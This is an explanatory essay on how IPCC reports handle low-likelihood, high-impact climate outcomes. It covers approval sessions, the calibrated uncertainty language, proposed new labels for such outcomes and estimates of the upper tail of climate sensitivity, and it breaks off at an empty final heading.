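# How IPCC reports handle low-likelihood, high-impact climate outcomes, and the case for a report on catastrophic change

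## How the IPCC writes its reports and what it calls a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and 195 countries are now members. The IPCC does no research and keeps no climate records of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers and summarise what is known, according to *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service on UN environmental talks.

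Much of that summary covers outcomes that the scientists think are likely. A smaller part covers outcomes that would do great harm but are improbable or have an unknown probability, such as the collapse of a large part of the Antarctic ice sheet or warming well above the central estimate. The IPCC calls these low-likelihood, high-impact (LLHI) outcomes. The science and the procedure that turns papers into a report both affect what governments read about them.

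The IPCC has three Working Groups. Working Group I (WGI) assesses the physical science, Working Group II (WGII) the effects on people and ecosystems and the ways to adapt, and Working Group III (WGIII) the ways to cut emissions. Each writes one volume of an assessment report, the full review that the IPCC produces every five to seven years, and authors from all three then write a synthesis. The IPCC finished its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) in 2023 and is now writing the seventh (AR7). Within a cycle, governments can also commission special reports on single subjects, such as the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. This division of labour complicates the assessment of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, because WGI assesses how likely an outcome such as an ice-sheet collapse is, while WGII assesses the harm it would cause.

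### From journal paper to approved summary

Each Working Group's volume consists mainly of the chapters, which are the scientists' own text, and the Summary for Policymakers (SPM), which governments approve. The SPM is about thirty pages long in AR6's WGI volume, and is probably the only part that most readers outside the field open.

Ice-sheet modellers had published papers on instabilities that could make Antarctica lose ice much faster, and in 2021 the IPCC included that possibility in the Summary for Policymakers of the Working Group I volume of its Sixth Assessment Report.

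Under IPCC procedures amended in October 2013 (IPCC, 2013), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline of a report before any authors are selected. The Panel, meaning the member governments in session, then decides whether to write the report and settles its scope, schedule and budget. Authors are responsible for the items in the outline. An extreme outcome that isn't in the outline can still come up in a chapter, but nobody is assigned to cover it.

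Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The Working Group's Bureau, a committee elected by governments, chooses among them, aiming for a mix of views, regions, genders and previous IPCC experience. The authors then draft the chapters, mainly from peer-reviewed literature. This protects quality, but it leaves them little evidence on poorly studied outcomes, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Authors must describe competing views that have significant support, and they rate their findings in a fixed vocabulary for confidence and probability. If only a few models include a process that could make the Antarctic ice sheet unstable, for example, the authors have good reason to give the result "low confidence", which makes it easy to keep in the body of the chapter but leave out of the summary.

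Three rounds of review follow:

- Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
- Experts and governments comment on the second draft and on a first version of the SPM. Each government sends a single set of comments.
- Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the SPM.

The authors revise in consultation with review editors, normally two to four per chapter, who have written none of the text they oversee. The IPCC keeps the drafts confidential until it accepts the report, then publishes them with the review comments and the authors' replies. Readers can therefore find out, for example, in which draft a sentence about ice-sheet collapse was weakened and what the reviewers had asked for.

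The largest cut in findings probably comes in drafting the SPM, for which the Working Group's Co-Chairs are responsible. The first chapter of AR6's WGI volume ran to 215 pages in the version that governments accepted, and the volume had eleven more chapters, so the SPM has to leave out most findings of every kind.

In the final step, the approval session, delegates go through the SPM line by line. The IPCC approves the text by consensus, not majority vote. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, India's delegate argued in 2026 that the number of countries speaking for or against a position therefore does not matter. One delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. If disagreement remains at the end, the Panel can note it. The authors also attend, and their view carries weight because approval certifies that the SPM is consistent with the chapters. Governments are not supposed to insert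 a finding that the chapters lack, but they can press for a different verb, a qualifier, a less prominent place or a deletion.

Governments "accept" the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing them line by line, and the cover carries a notice that the Working Group has not approved the text in detail. After acceptance, the authors may change a chapter only to make small editorial corrections or to bring it into line with the SPM. Changes negotiated in the thirty-page SPM can therefore lead to changes in the chapters it summarizes.

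### The Antarctic finding before governments

About 300 delegates met online for the WGI approval session, which took 11 meeting days in July and August 2021. The draft paragraph on ice referred to LLHI outcomes that would strongly increase Antarctic ice loss for centuries under high emissions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), India objected that such events were speculative and that impacts belonged to WGII. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the French climate scientist who co-chaired WGI, replied that an IPCC special report on extreme events had already used the term. The United States argued that these were physical processes which scientists could model and which might have left evidence in the past, so the remaining question was how likely they were.

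Germany and Luxembourg wanted the paragraph to include the term "tipping points", meaning critical thresholds beyond which a system reorganises. The authors at first resisted because the term would need a complicated explanation, then offered a version with a footnote. India called that speculative too, but the approved paragraph contains the term. Germany also wanted the headline statement above the paragraph to mention tipping points, but the authors refused, saying that this would reflect neither the paragraphs below nor the chapters.

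Similar disputes continued through the rest of the session. India called the headline of a subsection on low-likelihood outcomes speculative, and Saudi Arabia said its uncertainty was unhelpful. Denmark, supported by seven other countries, replied that LLHI events were highly relevant to policy, and delegates approved the headline with only an added reference to the chapters. Canada proposed removing an LLHI curve from a figure on sea level because confidence in it was low, but delegates approved the figure's visual display unchanged. India also wanted to delete a paragraph on sequences of large volcanic eruptions unless someone could explain its relevance, and the authors kept it after rewriting it heavily.

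In 2021, the attempts to delete text failed and some of the requests for more succeeded. But this was one session of one Working Group, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin could report only what delegates argued about. If the Co-Chairs had already left a claim out of the draft to avoid a fight, there would be no objection to report.

### One name for two cases

The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* to AR6's synthesis report defines a low-likelihood, high-impact (LLHI) outcome as one whose "probability of occurrence is low or not well known" and whose potential impacts on society and ecosystems could be high. The definition covers both outcomes known to be unlikely and outcomes whose likelihood is poorly known.

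Climate sensitivity is an example of the first. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual warming after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. AR6 gives a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, meaning a probability of at least 90 per cent that ECS lies within it and at most 10 per cent that it lies outside. A figure in the WGI volume labels the values outside this range as low-likelihood outcomes. An ECS above 5 °C is in the upper tail, the improbable end of the probability distribution where the warming is greatest. The probability estimate is a judgement from several lines of evidence and could be wrong, but a planner can still consider it alongside the harm that such warming would do.

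Antarctic ice is an example of the second. When delegates in 2021 asked for probabilities, the authors told them that "cannot be ruled out" was the best available estimate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, because nobody could assess a likelihood for something as deeply uncertain as a strong increase in Antarctic melting. Deep uncertainty is a technical term here. It describes a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, any of the following:

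- the right model of how the system works
- the probabilities to assign to its key variables
- how to value the possible outcomes against one another.

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of the subject written mostly by AR6 authors, sets out the IPCC's definition. The first two items in that definition are the ones that matter for the ice sheet. The chance of rapid ice loss may be tiny or uncomfortably large, so a planner who wants to multiply probability by harm has no probability to use.

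AR6's authors used another tool for such cases, the storyline: a physically consistent account of how an event could unfold, which they give without a probability. WGI's chapter on the ocean and ice, for instance, has a storyline of very high sea-level rise and of the early warning signs that might announce it. A reader learns what would have to happen and what scientists would see first. (IPCC authors also speak of storylines when they mean narratives about future societies and their emissions, a usage that goes back to a special report on emissions scenarios in 2000. The physical kind is the one that bears on LLHI outcomes.)

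The definition in the WGI chapter text that governments accepted in August 2021 covered only events whose probability "is low". A footnote in the approved SPM also included outcomes whose probability is not well known, and the chapter authors then replaced their definition to match. This is a small example of the SPM changing the underlying report, as described above. In this case the change made the text more accurate, because the Antarctic case had never fitted the narrower wording.

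The definition includes outcomes whose probability is not well known, but the name mentions only low likelihood, and the glossary entry itself goes on to call them "such low-likelihood outcomes". A reader who sees the label beside Antarctic ice loss could reasonably conclude that the IPCC had worked out the odds and found them small. Scientists at a workshop that the IPCC co-sponsored in November 2025 made this complaint and proposed a new label, according to the proceedings in the WMO's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026). The definition also gives no threshold for "low" and no scale for "high", so each author team decides what qualifies.

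### How the subject entered the reports

The idea dates back to the IPCC's First Assessment Report in 1990. According to the preface to the WMO proceedings, that report drew on evidence from ancient climates and on theoretical models to introduce the notions of "abrupt change", "irreversibility" and "surprises", but its authors were confident that further research would reduce the uncertainties in climate forecasts. The second report, in 1995, attributed possible surprises to non-linearities, which are responses of the climate out of proportion to the push it receives, and acknowledged that these might make some predictions inherently unreliable. Governments need different advice if uncertainty may be permanent than if more research will resolve it, and most of the later argument stems from that difference.

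The third report, in 2001, gave the subject a fixed place in the assessment of risk by making large-scale singular events one of five broad categories of climate risk, the "Reasons for Concern". It also included the first "burning embers" diagrams, which show how each risk rises with warming. In the same cycle, the IPCC wrote its first guidance on uncertainty for all three Working Groups, as *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recounts. In the fourth report (AR4), in 2007, WGI gathered abrupt change and surprises into a box within a chapter, and the subject reached the SPMs, which put it in front of every government. For the fifth report, WGI covered tipping points in general and irreversibility in particular, while WGII considered how abrupt changes would affect people and ecosystems.

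AR6 discussed LLHI outcomes in many places, and the preface to its WGI volume lists them, along with physical storylines, among the key new topics. One WGI chapter defines the terms, another describes worlds that warm more than expected, another covers ice sheets and sea level, and others cover regional change and extreme weather. The consequences for people are in WGII's separate volume. The subject received far more attention than before, but a reader who wanted to know how bad things could get had to piece together the answer from chapters by different teams. Authors and other scientists had meanwhile come to use the terminology inconsistently, which, according to the WMO preface, has confused the public and in some cases put people off. For AR7, governments have agreed to a WGI chapter devoted to abrupt changes, LLHI events and tipping points.

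## How the IPCC words uncertainty

IPCC authors attach phrases such as "high confidence" and "very likely" to their main findings, and each phrase has a fixed meaning. Scientists call this calibrated language. "Very unlikely" means a probability between 0 and 10 per cent. When authors have "low confidence" in a projection, they give no probability. The two phrases sound alike, so a hurried reader can easily mistake "low confidence" for "very unlikely".

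*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set the current rules. It gave one procedure to all three Working Groups, which had until then handled uncertainty in different ways. An InterAcademy Council review of the IPCC that summer included six recommendations on evidence and uncertainty, and the Panel urged authors to follow the new note. AR6 also used it.

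### From evidence to probability

Groups of experts tend to converge on one view, become overconfident in it, and anchor on numbers from earlier reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each author write down a private estimate of the uncertainty before the team discusses or rates a finding. Otherwise, the team may settle on a range too narrow to include the tails. Experts also tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which comes from an incomplete or mistaken understanding of how a system works. If every model leaves out one of the ways an ice sheet can break up, their projections of ice loss may agree with one another and all be too low.

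The team then rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. It rates the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good work point the same way. The two ratings make a grid of nine combinations, and a finding's place on the grid determines what the authors may do next:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, they give a level of confidence or a probability.
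- With robust evidence or high agreement but not both, they do the same if they can, and otherwise report the two ratings.
- With limited evidence and low agreement, they report the two ratings and stop.

These rules cover six of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. For the other three, such as medium evidence with medium agreement, author teams have to use their discretion.

Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It expresses the author team's judgement of whether a finding is valid, and it rises with evidence and agreement. No formula converts evidence and agreement into a confidence level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability.

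Probabilities have their own scale, the likelihood scale, which authors may use only when the evidence supports a number:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
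| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges on the likelihood scale overlap, and their boundaries are meant to be fuzzy. An outcome with a 30 per cent chance is "unlikely", and so is one with a chance of one in a thousand, although authors should choose the phrase that conveys the most information. The scale has no step below "exceptionally unlikely", so that phrase covers both a chance of one in 100 and a chance of one in 100,000, which call for very different precautions when the outcome is a catastrophe. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give the probability itself when they know enough to do so. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

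To decide which scale applies, authors ask how much scientists know about the quantity in question. The note has six cases, from the least known to the best known:

- Scientists understand the process poorly or can't measure it. Authors report only evidence and agreement.
- Scientists know the direction of a change but not its size. Authors give a confidence level if possible.
- Scientists know the order of magnitude. Authors again give a confidence level if possible, and state their assumptions.
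- Scientists can give a range. Authors attach a likelihood to it if possible, and otherwise only a confidence level.
- Scientists can give a probability for an event or a range. Authors state the likelihood, and their confidence should be high or very high.
- Scientists can give a whole probability distribution. Authors show it or list its percentiles, on the same condition about confidence.

Mastrandrea and colleagues write that because risk depends on both probability and consequence, information about improbable outcomes can be especially important. But they do not require IPCC authors to report it. They say authors should give probabilities outside a range "if appropriate", "consider" describing the tails of the distribution, and quantify them "to the extent possible".

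### One quantity and one extreme

AR6 gives both a range and a likelihood for equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is very likely between 2 and 5 °C. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest also stating the reverse of such a finding, because people react differently to a 10 per cent chance of dying and a 90 per cent chance of surviving. In this case, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that the true value lies outside the range. The finding doesn't divide that 10 per cent between the two ends, so the chance of a value above 5 °C could be anything from almost nothing to 10 per cent. A planner can still multiply that upper limit by the harm to find the largest expected loss.

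Rapid Antarctic ice loss ranks near the bottom of the scale for how precisely a finding can be stated. It would raise sea level, but how much and when are unclear. Because the evidence is limited and experts disagree about the processes involved, IPCC authors could not assign a likelihood, and they labeled the projections that include these processes "low confidence". Read strictly, the 2010 rules seem to call for no confidence level at all for such a finding, only the ratings "limited evidence" and "low agreement".

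A likelihood rating for an outcome also implies a rating for its opposite. If an outcome is likely, with a probability of at least 66 per cent, its opposite is unlikely, with a probability of at most about 33 per cent. But according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in its opposite. IPCC authors could have low confidence that Antarctica will lose ice abruptly this century and also low confidence that it won't. Low confidence means that a finding is the best statement they can make for now and that later discoveries may change it.

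### How a low-confidence finding loses its place

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell report authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only for "areas of major concern", and to explain carefully why they present them. This is sensible for most subjects because it keeps weak claims from filling the SPM. The rule allows findings about ice-sheet collapse, which is clearly a major concern. But report authors have to make a special case for including them and fit the explanation into a document of about thirty pages, which they don't have to do for a well-supported range.

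A finding without a number is also harder to reuse. An economist can put a climate sensitivity of 2 to 5 °C into a model, and a journalist can put it in a headline. Neither can use "low confidence" this way, so documents that draw on the SPM will probably omit such a finding even when the SPM includes it.

The history of the phrase "low confidence" adds to the confusion. The IPCC's third report tied each confidence level to a range of probabilities, with "very low" at 0 to 5 per cent, and the scale that followed kept the link. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) reproduced that later scale, in which very high confidence in a fact meant at least 9 chances in 10 of being correct, high about 8, medium about 5, low about 2 and very low less than 1. Anyone who learned that scale was right to read "low confidence" as "probably wrong". The IPCC's 2010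 guidance note stopped defining confidence by probability. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), by the Working Group Co-Chairs, describes the distinction between confidence and likelihood as more explicit in the newer guidance. But the words stayed the same, so a reader who has not seen the guidance has no way of knowing that their meaning changed.

The order in which findings are listed may add to the problem. According to the WMO proceedings, scientists at the November 2025 workshop that the IPCC co-sponsored suggested sorting findings by confidence, and thought this works very well for Summaries for Policymakers and factsheets. Sorting this way makes a summary easier to read, but it puts the worst outcomes last if scientists understand them least.

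Mastrandrea and colleagues note that authors can frame a finding to avoid either false positives (claims that turn out to be untrue) or false negatives (real effects they fail to report). Giving prominence only to well-supported findings protects the IPCC from false alarms. But when an outcome would be severe and irreversible, a missed warning could do far more harm than a false one, so the same rule may not be appropriate for both average rainfall and ice sheets.

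Authors have overcome these pressures. The 2012 special report on extreme events stressed that information about extremes is useful even when confidence in it is not high. AR5 then included far more low-confidence statements than AR4, where its authors thought the information mattered for decisions. AR6 presented its low-confidence sea-level projections in key figures and tables, including some in the Summary for Policymakers. Critics still argue that IPCC risk assessment focuses too much on average estimates and too little on tails, and that authors don't adequately describe the knowledge behind their low-confidence judgements.

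The 2010 note contains a partial remedy that could be used more. Where one finding depends on another, authors can rate the cause and the effect separately. This could help with a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards in the Atlantic. Participants at the 2025 workshop listed the effects of a collapse among the points they agreed on most, but they also put the AMOC among the most uncertain subjects because of problems with models and observations. Authors who rate the collapse and its effects separately can state with some assurance what a collapse would do and say that its probability is poorly known, instead of reporting one weak finding that covers both. Mastrandrea and colleagues thought this approach might suit such high-consequence cases.

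### What readers and planners do with the words

Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret likelihood terms differently depending on how bad they think the consequences would be. "Very unlikely" could then suggest a different probability for a dry summer than for the loss of an ice sheet, although the table gives the same range for both. This is a good reason to print the numbers next to the words, though that isn't possible for outcomes whose probability nobody knows.

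Sue Escott, a communications specialist who advised the 2025 workshop, told participants that people who hear of a "very small chance" that something will happen tend to conclude that it might, while people who hear of a "low likelihood" tend to conclude that it probably won't. This was professional advice and she presented no experiment for it, but it is plausible. If she is right, the IPCC's "low-likelihood, high-impact" label may lead readers to assume that the outcomes it describes probably won't happen.

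A likelihood term that is precise enough for scientists may be too coarse for planners. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* gives the example of a river basin where scientists judge an extreme rainstorm to be "extremely unlikely", which means a probability of 0 to 5 per cent. Flood managers might act very differently at 1 per cent than at 5. Suppose that these are yearly probabilities and that the flood would cost a city €1 billion. The expected loss is then €10 million a year at 1 per cent and €50 million at 5 per cent, so a flood defence that costs €30 million a year pays for itself only in the second case. The scientists have followed the rules, but the city can't tell from their range whether the defence is worth building.

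Scientists may have high confidence that the winds and rain of an extreme storm won't change much from the historical record, but be unable to produce a new probability distribution. Structural engineers can then keep using the old figures, as long as the decision can be reversed. So planners can sometimes calculate the best option without a likelihood, though having one isn't always enough.

For climate sensitivity, a cautious planner can use the upper limit on the probability of an extreme value. There is no such limit for Antarctic ice, but a planner can find the sea level at which a coastal plan fails, say 1 metre, and check whether AR6's low-confidence projections reach it during the plan's lifetime. This shows where the plan is weak, but how much to spend on strengthening it still depends on how seriously the planner takes a projection in which scientists have low confidence.

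Authors can also give a probability and a confidence level together. Under the guidance, any likelihood should have high or very high confidence behind it, but WGI reported probabilities for its main sea-level projections with only medium confidence, and said so alongside them. This is arguably more useful than following the guidance. A city can use such a probability for decisions where a mistake is easy to correct, and add a safety margin where it isn't.

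A confidence level also doesn't show whether the uncertainty is likely to shrink. Researchers who study deep uncertainty distinguish cases where scientists could get the missing evidence with reasonable time and effort, cases where they know what evidence they need but can't reasonably get it, and cases where no evidence would produce reliable probabilities. "Low confidence" can apply to all three. For a government deciding whether to build now or wait for better science, which case applies may matter more than the confidence level.

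### The rules for the Seventh Assessment Report

Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, studied how authors used the IPCC's uncertainty framework in the three special reports published after AR5. He noted that the framework had not changed since 2010, even though critics thought that AR5's authors had applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its three scales (evidence and agreement, confidence, and likelihood) remained unclear. In AR5, WGI mostly used likelihoods, WGII mostly confidence, and WGIII mostly evidence and agreement. The groups' practices were more similar in AR6, when all three used confidence levels where they could not give probabilities. But the literature is growing so fast that authors find it harder to judge the quality of each study and show how it contributed to a rating.

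*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* proposes new guidance for AR7. The 2010 note covers how to describe what scientists know. A new one could add advice on how to assess strategies when probabilities are missing. Such strategies include low-regret measures, which do some good whatever happens, and plans that change as evidence comes in.

The IPCC does not seem to have published a replacement for the 2010 note, so AR7's authors are probably still using it. In February 2026 the IPCC held two workshops at the University of Reading, one of them on methods of assessment. The IPCC (2026) expected the results to provide critical guidance for AR7's leadership and authors. According to *IPCC workshops*, a notice on the British government's website, one aim was to find out how systematic review methods, which set out in advance how to search for and select studies, could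 strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. An IPCC (2026) slide from the joint opening session lists confidence language among the specific requirements of an assessment, so some form of calibrated language will probably stay.

Little time remains for a thorough revision of the rules. *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* (Davies, 2026) reports that WGI's authors met in Arusha, Tanzania, in November 2026, after outside experts had reviewed their first draft. New rules would now reach them after they had drafted their chapters and chosen many of their ratings.

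### A new name for low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The 2025 workshop in Paris made its most concrete proposal about labels, which are easier to change than a rating system. In a poll on the first morning, participants sorted climate events into the IPCC's existing categories, such as tipping point, abrupt change and LLHI outcome. The organisers wanted to show the range of participants' views and the ambiguity of the definitions, which participants largely favoured revising in a later poll.

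Because "low likelihood" suggests odds that the IPCC never worked out, the drafting group proposed "High Impact Potential" (HIP) events instead, and defined them as events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be "severely consequential" on a large scale. The definition covers slow changes such as permafrost thaw and sea-level rise as well as sudden ones. (The group advised against shortening the name to HIPE.)

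One breakout group suggested "plausible", but the drafters found it weak in English. They also considered "possible" but chose "potential" because it could fit the IPCC's definition of risk. They put "high impact" first so that readers would apply "potential" to the event and not to its effects. This may not work, because "high impact potential" can just as well mean a potential for high impact, which describes many ordinary hazards.

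The other candidate was "high-impact unknown-likelihood" (HIUL). It comes from a parallel review of tipping points by more than 75 authors under the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research and organised the workshop with the IPCC. With this label, readers can't overlook that the probability is unknown. But it may overstate the ignorance in some cases. Climate models project that the AMOC will weaken this century and that a collapse is unlikely. Scientists have good reasons to distrust the models on this point, but the projections still provide some information about the probability. The word "unknown" could also be awkward in an approval session, since India's delegates objected in 2021 that several of these outcomes were speculative.

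Both labels raise a problem that the proposal does not resolve. The new definition excludes outcomes that scientists know to be improbable, which AR6's definition included. It would seem to exclude a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, which is also hard to call an "event" because it is a property of the climate system. Authors could reply that the probability of the extreme tail is poorly known. If they don't, AR7 will need a second term for outcomes that scientists have assessed as improbable, which can do just as much harm.

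The drafters did not settle the spatial scale. They wanted to exclude local events, which other chapters treat as weather and climate extremes, but could not choose between "regional to global" and "large". When they presented the definitions on the last day, participants were still asking how best to convey that an outcome is both high-impact and deeply uncertain. The workshop's proposals went to AR7's authors the following week as recommendations, and the IPCC has not endorsed them. The WGI chapter on the subject still has "low-likelihood high impact events" in its title, which governments agreed to before the workshop.

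## High warming: emissions scenarios and climate sensitivity

The world could become much hotter than governments expect mainly if climate sensitivity is above 5 °C, a possibility that fits badly under the labels proposed for AR7, or if people emit far more greenhouse gas than now seems likely. AR6 gives probabilities for the climate's response to emissions but not for the emissions themselves. For example, its very likely range for warming under its highest emissions scenario reaches 5.7 °C above the 1850–1900 average by 2081–2100, but the report doesn't estimate how likely emissions are to follow that scenario.

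Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, add a third uncertainty, the carbon cycle. Land and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit. If they absorb less in a warmer world, the same emissions will leave more carbon dioxide in the air. This uncertainty belongs with the climate's response because people don't choose how much land and oceans absorb.

### Why emissions have no probability

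Governments can't change climate sensitivity, and scientists can test estimates of it against past warming. Emissions in 2080 depend on future elections, inventions and wars, and on how governments react to the projections. If the IPCC told governments that high emissions were improbable, they might do less to cut them, which would make high emissions a little more probable.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the scenarios, or assumed future courses of emissions, that climate modellers are now running for AR7. They note that some researchers have estimated probabilities for future emissions, but they decline to do so because the methods require subjective judgements on which the field doesn't agree. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and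 they admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement too. Calling a scenario plausible is already a rough statement about its probability, so the IPCC's treatments of emissions and climate sensitivity differ less in principle than they seem to.

The drawback of leaving out scenario probabilities is that readers supply their own. Some use published estimates. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which proposed an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, cites one that gives a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. Others have treated the highest scenario as the expected one.

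### How AR6 estimated climate sensitivity

Within the very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, AR6's best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity is 3 °C and its likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C. It is virtually certain that the value exceeds 1.5 °C. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, the WGI chapter on the subject, used four lines of evidence:

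- physical understanding of the feedbacks that amplify or dampen warming
- the warming that instruments have recorded
- paleoclimates, meaning the temperatures and carbon dioxide levels of the distant past
- emergent constraints, which are relationships across many climate models between something scientists can observe and the models' sensitivity.

The upper end of climate sensitivity is hard to pin down because an even uncertainty about feedbacks produces a lopsided uncertainty about warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.93 extra watts per square metre. As the planet warms, it loses more heat to space, and Forster and colleagues estimate that the net loss grows by 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree. Dividing 3.93 by 1.16 gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C, the warming at which the extra loss balances the extra heat. Their very likely range for the loss per degree,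 0.51 to 1.81, extends equally far on both sides of 1.16, but a loss of 1.81 gives a sensitivity of 2.2 °C, while a loss of 0.51 gives 7.7 °C. Clouds contribute most to the uncertainty about feedbacks, although research since AR5 has cut the uncertainty about clouds by about half.

The other lines of evidence have to lower that upper end, and the instrumental record is not enough on its own. AR5 treated recorded warming as a limit on sensitivity at both ends, but Forster and colleagues use it only for the lower end. They expect feedbacks, especially cloud feedbacks, to amplify warming more than they have so far as the pattern of surface warming shifts over the coming decades, so the record could make the climate look less sensitive than it is.

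Forster and colleagues gave each line of evidence its own range, or only an upper or lower limit where the evidence supported no more, and then assessed the lines together. The lines agreed well. All of them help to rule out climate sensitivities below 1.5 °C, but together they can't rule out values above 5 °C. Forster and colleagues therefore have only medium confidence in the 5 °C bound, which matters most for catastrophic outcomes, and high confidence in the others.

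*Future Global Climate*, the IPCC's WGI chapter on projections, finds that a very high climate sensitivity would require several things to be true at once. Particle pollution or the pattern of ocean warming would have to have held back a lot of past warming, clouds would have to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of ancient temperatures would have to be substantially wrong. The chapter rates each of these unlikely or very unlikely but rules none of them out.

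AR6 also did not adopt the spread of climate models as its range for climate sensitivity. CMIP6, the generation of models used in AR6, is on average more sensitive than its predecessor, and its spread is wider than the assessed range. In some models, the higher sensitivity followed from efforts to make clouds outside the tropics match satellite observations, so improving one part of the model made the overall result look less realistic. Some of the most sensitive models fit recent warming and past climates poorly, but AR6 still used them for insight into low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes.

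### The chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C

AR6's ranges don't directly give the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C, so a reader has to estimate it by fitting a curve to them. The term "very likely" allows up to a 10 per cent chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C, but the IPCC treats a very likely range as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which puts the chance at about 5 per cent.

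A lognormal distribution is a natural choice for climate sensitivity because it can't go below zero and has a longer tail at the top. Its median should be 3 °C and its 95th percentile 5 °C. The natural logarithm of 5/3 is 0.511, and the 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.511 ÷ 1.645, or 0.31. The logarithm of 4.5/3 is 0.405, so 4.5 °C lies 1.31 standard deviations above the median, and about 10 per cent of the distribution is higher.

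| Sensitivity | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|
| 4 °C | about 18% |
| 4.5 °C | about 10% |
| 5 °C | 5% |
| 6 °C | about 1% |

The curve is an approximation, not an IPCC result. It matches AR6 well at the upper end, where a central two-thirds range ending at 4 °C leaves about 17 per cent above that value. It fits less well at the lower end, where its 5th percentile is 1.8 °C, compared with 2 °C in AR6. The estimate of 1 per cent above 6 °C is the least reliable because it depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

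Kemp and colleagues give a much higher figure, an 18 per cent probability that the sensitivity is greater than 4.5 °C. They attribute it to the IPCC but cite the whole WGI report, with no chapter or page. The number is hard to reconcile with AR6's ranges. Even if all 10 per cent outside the very likely range lay above 5 °C, a lognormal curve with the same median would put only about 15 per cent above 4.5 °C.

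The simplest explanation is that the 18 per cent figure belongs to 4 °C, the top of AR6's likely range, and was attached to the wrong threshold. It may instead come from an older calculation, since AR5's likely range did end at 4.5 °C. A third possible source is a 2020 assessment organised by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which Kemp and colleagues cite in the same paragraph. According to the Met Office's *Global warming unlikely to be small*, that assessment found low sensitivities far less likely than scientists had thought and very high ones only slightly less likely.

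The correction roughly halves the probability but weakens their argument only slightly. They are right that the distribution has a heavier tail at the top than at the bottom, and a one-in-ten chance is still large for something that would make every emissions target far less safe.

### Evidence since AR6

The newest evidence bears more on the lower end of the range than on the upper. Forster and colleagues estimate that Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which the planet gains heat, rose from 0.50 watts per square metre in 1971–2006 to 0.79 in 2006–2018. Myhre, Hodnebrog, Loeb and Forster proposed in a 2025 *Science* paper (cited in *Analytical insights into the transient climate response*, 2026) that the observed trend in the imbalance may constrain models with low sensitivity.

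Evidence against low climate sensitivity raises the chance of high sensitivity, even if it has no direct bearing on high values. If such evidence ruled out everything below 2.5 °C, which holds about a sixth of AR6's probability, the remaining probabilities would have to grow by about a fifth to add up to one. The chance of exceeding 4.5 °C would then rise from 10 to nearly 12 per cent. Myhre and colleagues qualify their finding with "may", which is a reason not to make this adjustment yet.

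*Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) infers causal links between sea-surface temperatures in different regions and uses them to weight climate models. Its likely range for climate sensitivity is 2.35 to 4.81 °C, which is consistent with AR6 but has a higher upper bound. Models with a sensitivity below 3 °C or at least 4.5 °C matched the historical patterns better than those in between. This result is odd, and one new method isn't a good reason to widen the assessed range, but the result does suggest that the past pattern of ocean warming can't yet rule out high sensitivity.

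None of this has replaced AR6's sensitivity estimate. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) calculated the warming from the new scenarios with 841 versions of FaIR, a simple climate model. The developers calibrated these versions to AR6, so their median sensitivity is 3 °C and their 5th to 95th percentile range is 2.0 to 5.1 °C. The first runs of the full CMIP7 models, which AR7 will use, began in spring 2026.

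### AR6's high-warming storylines

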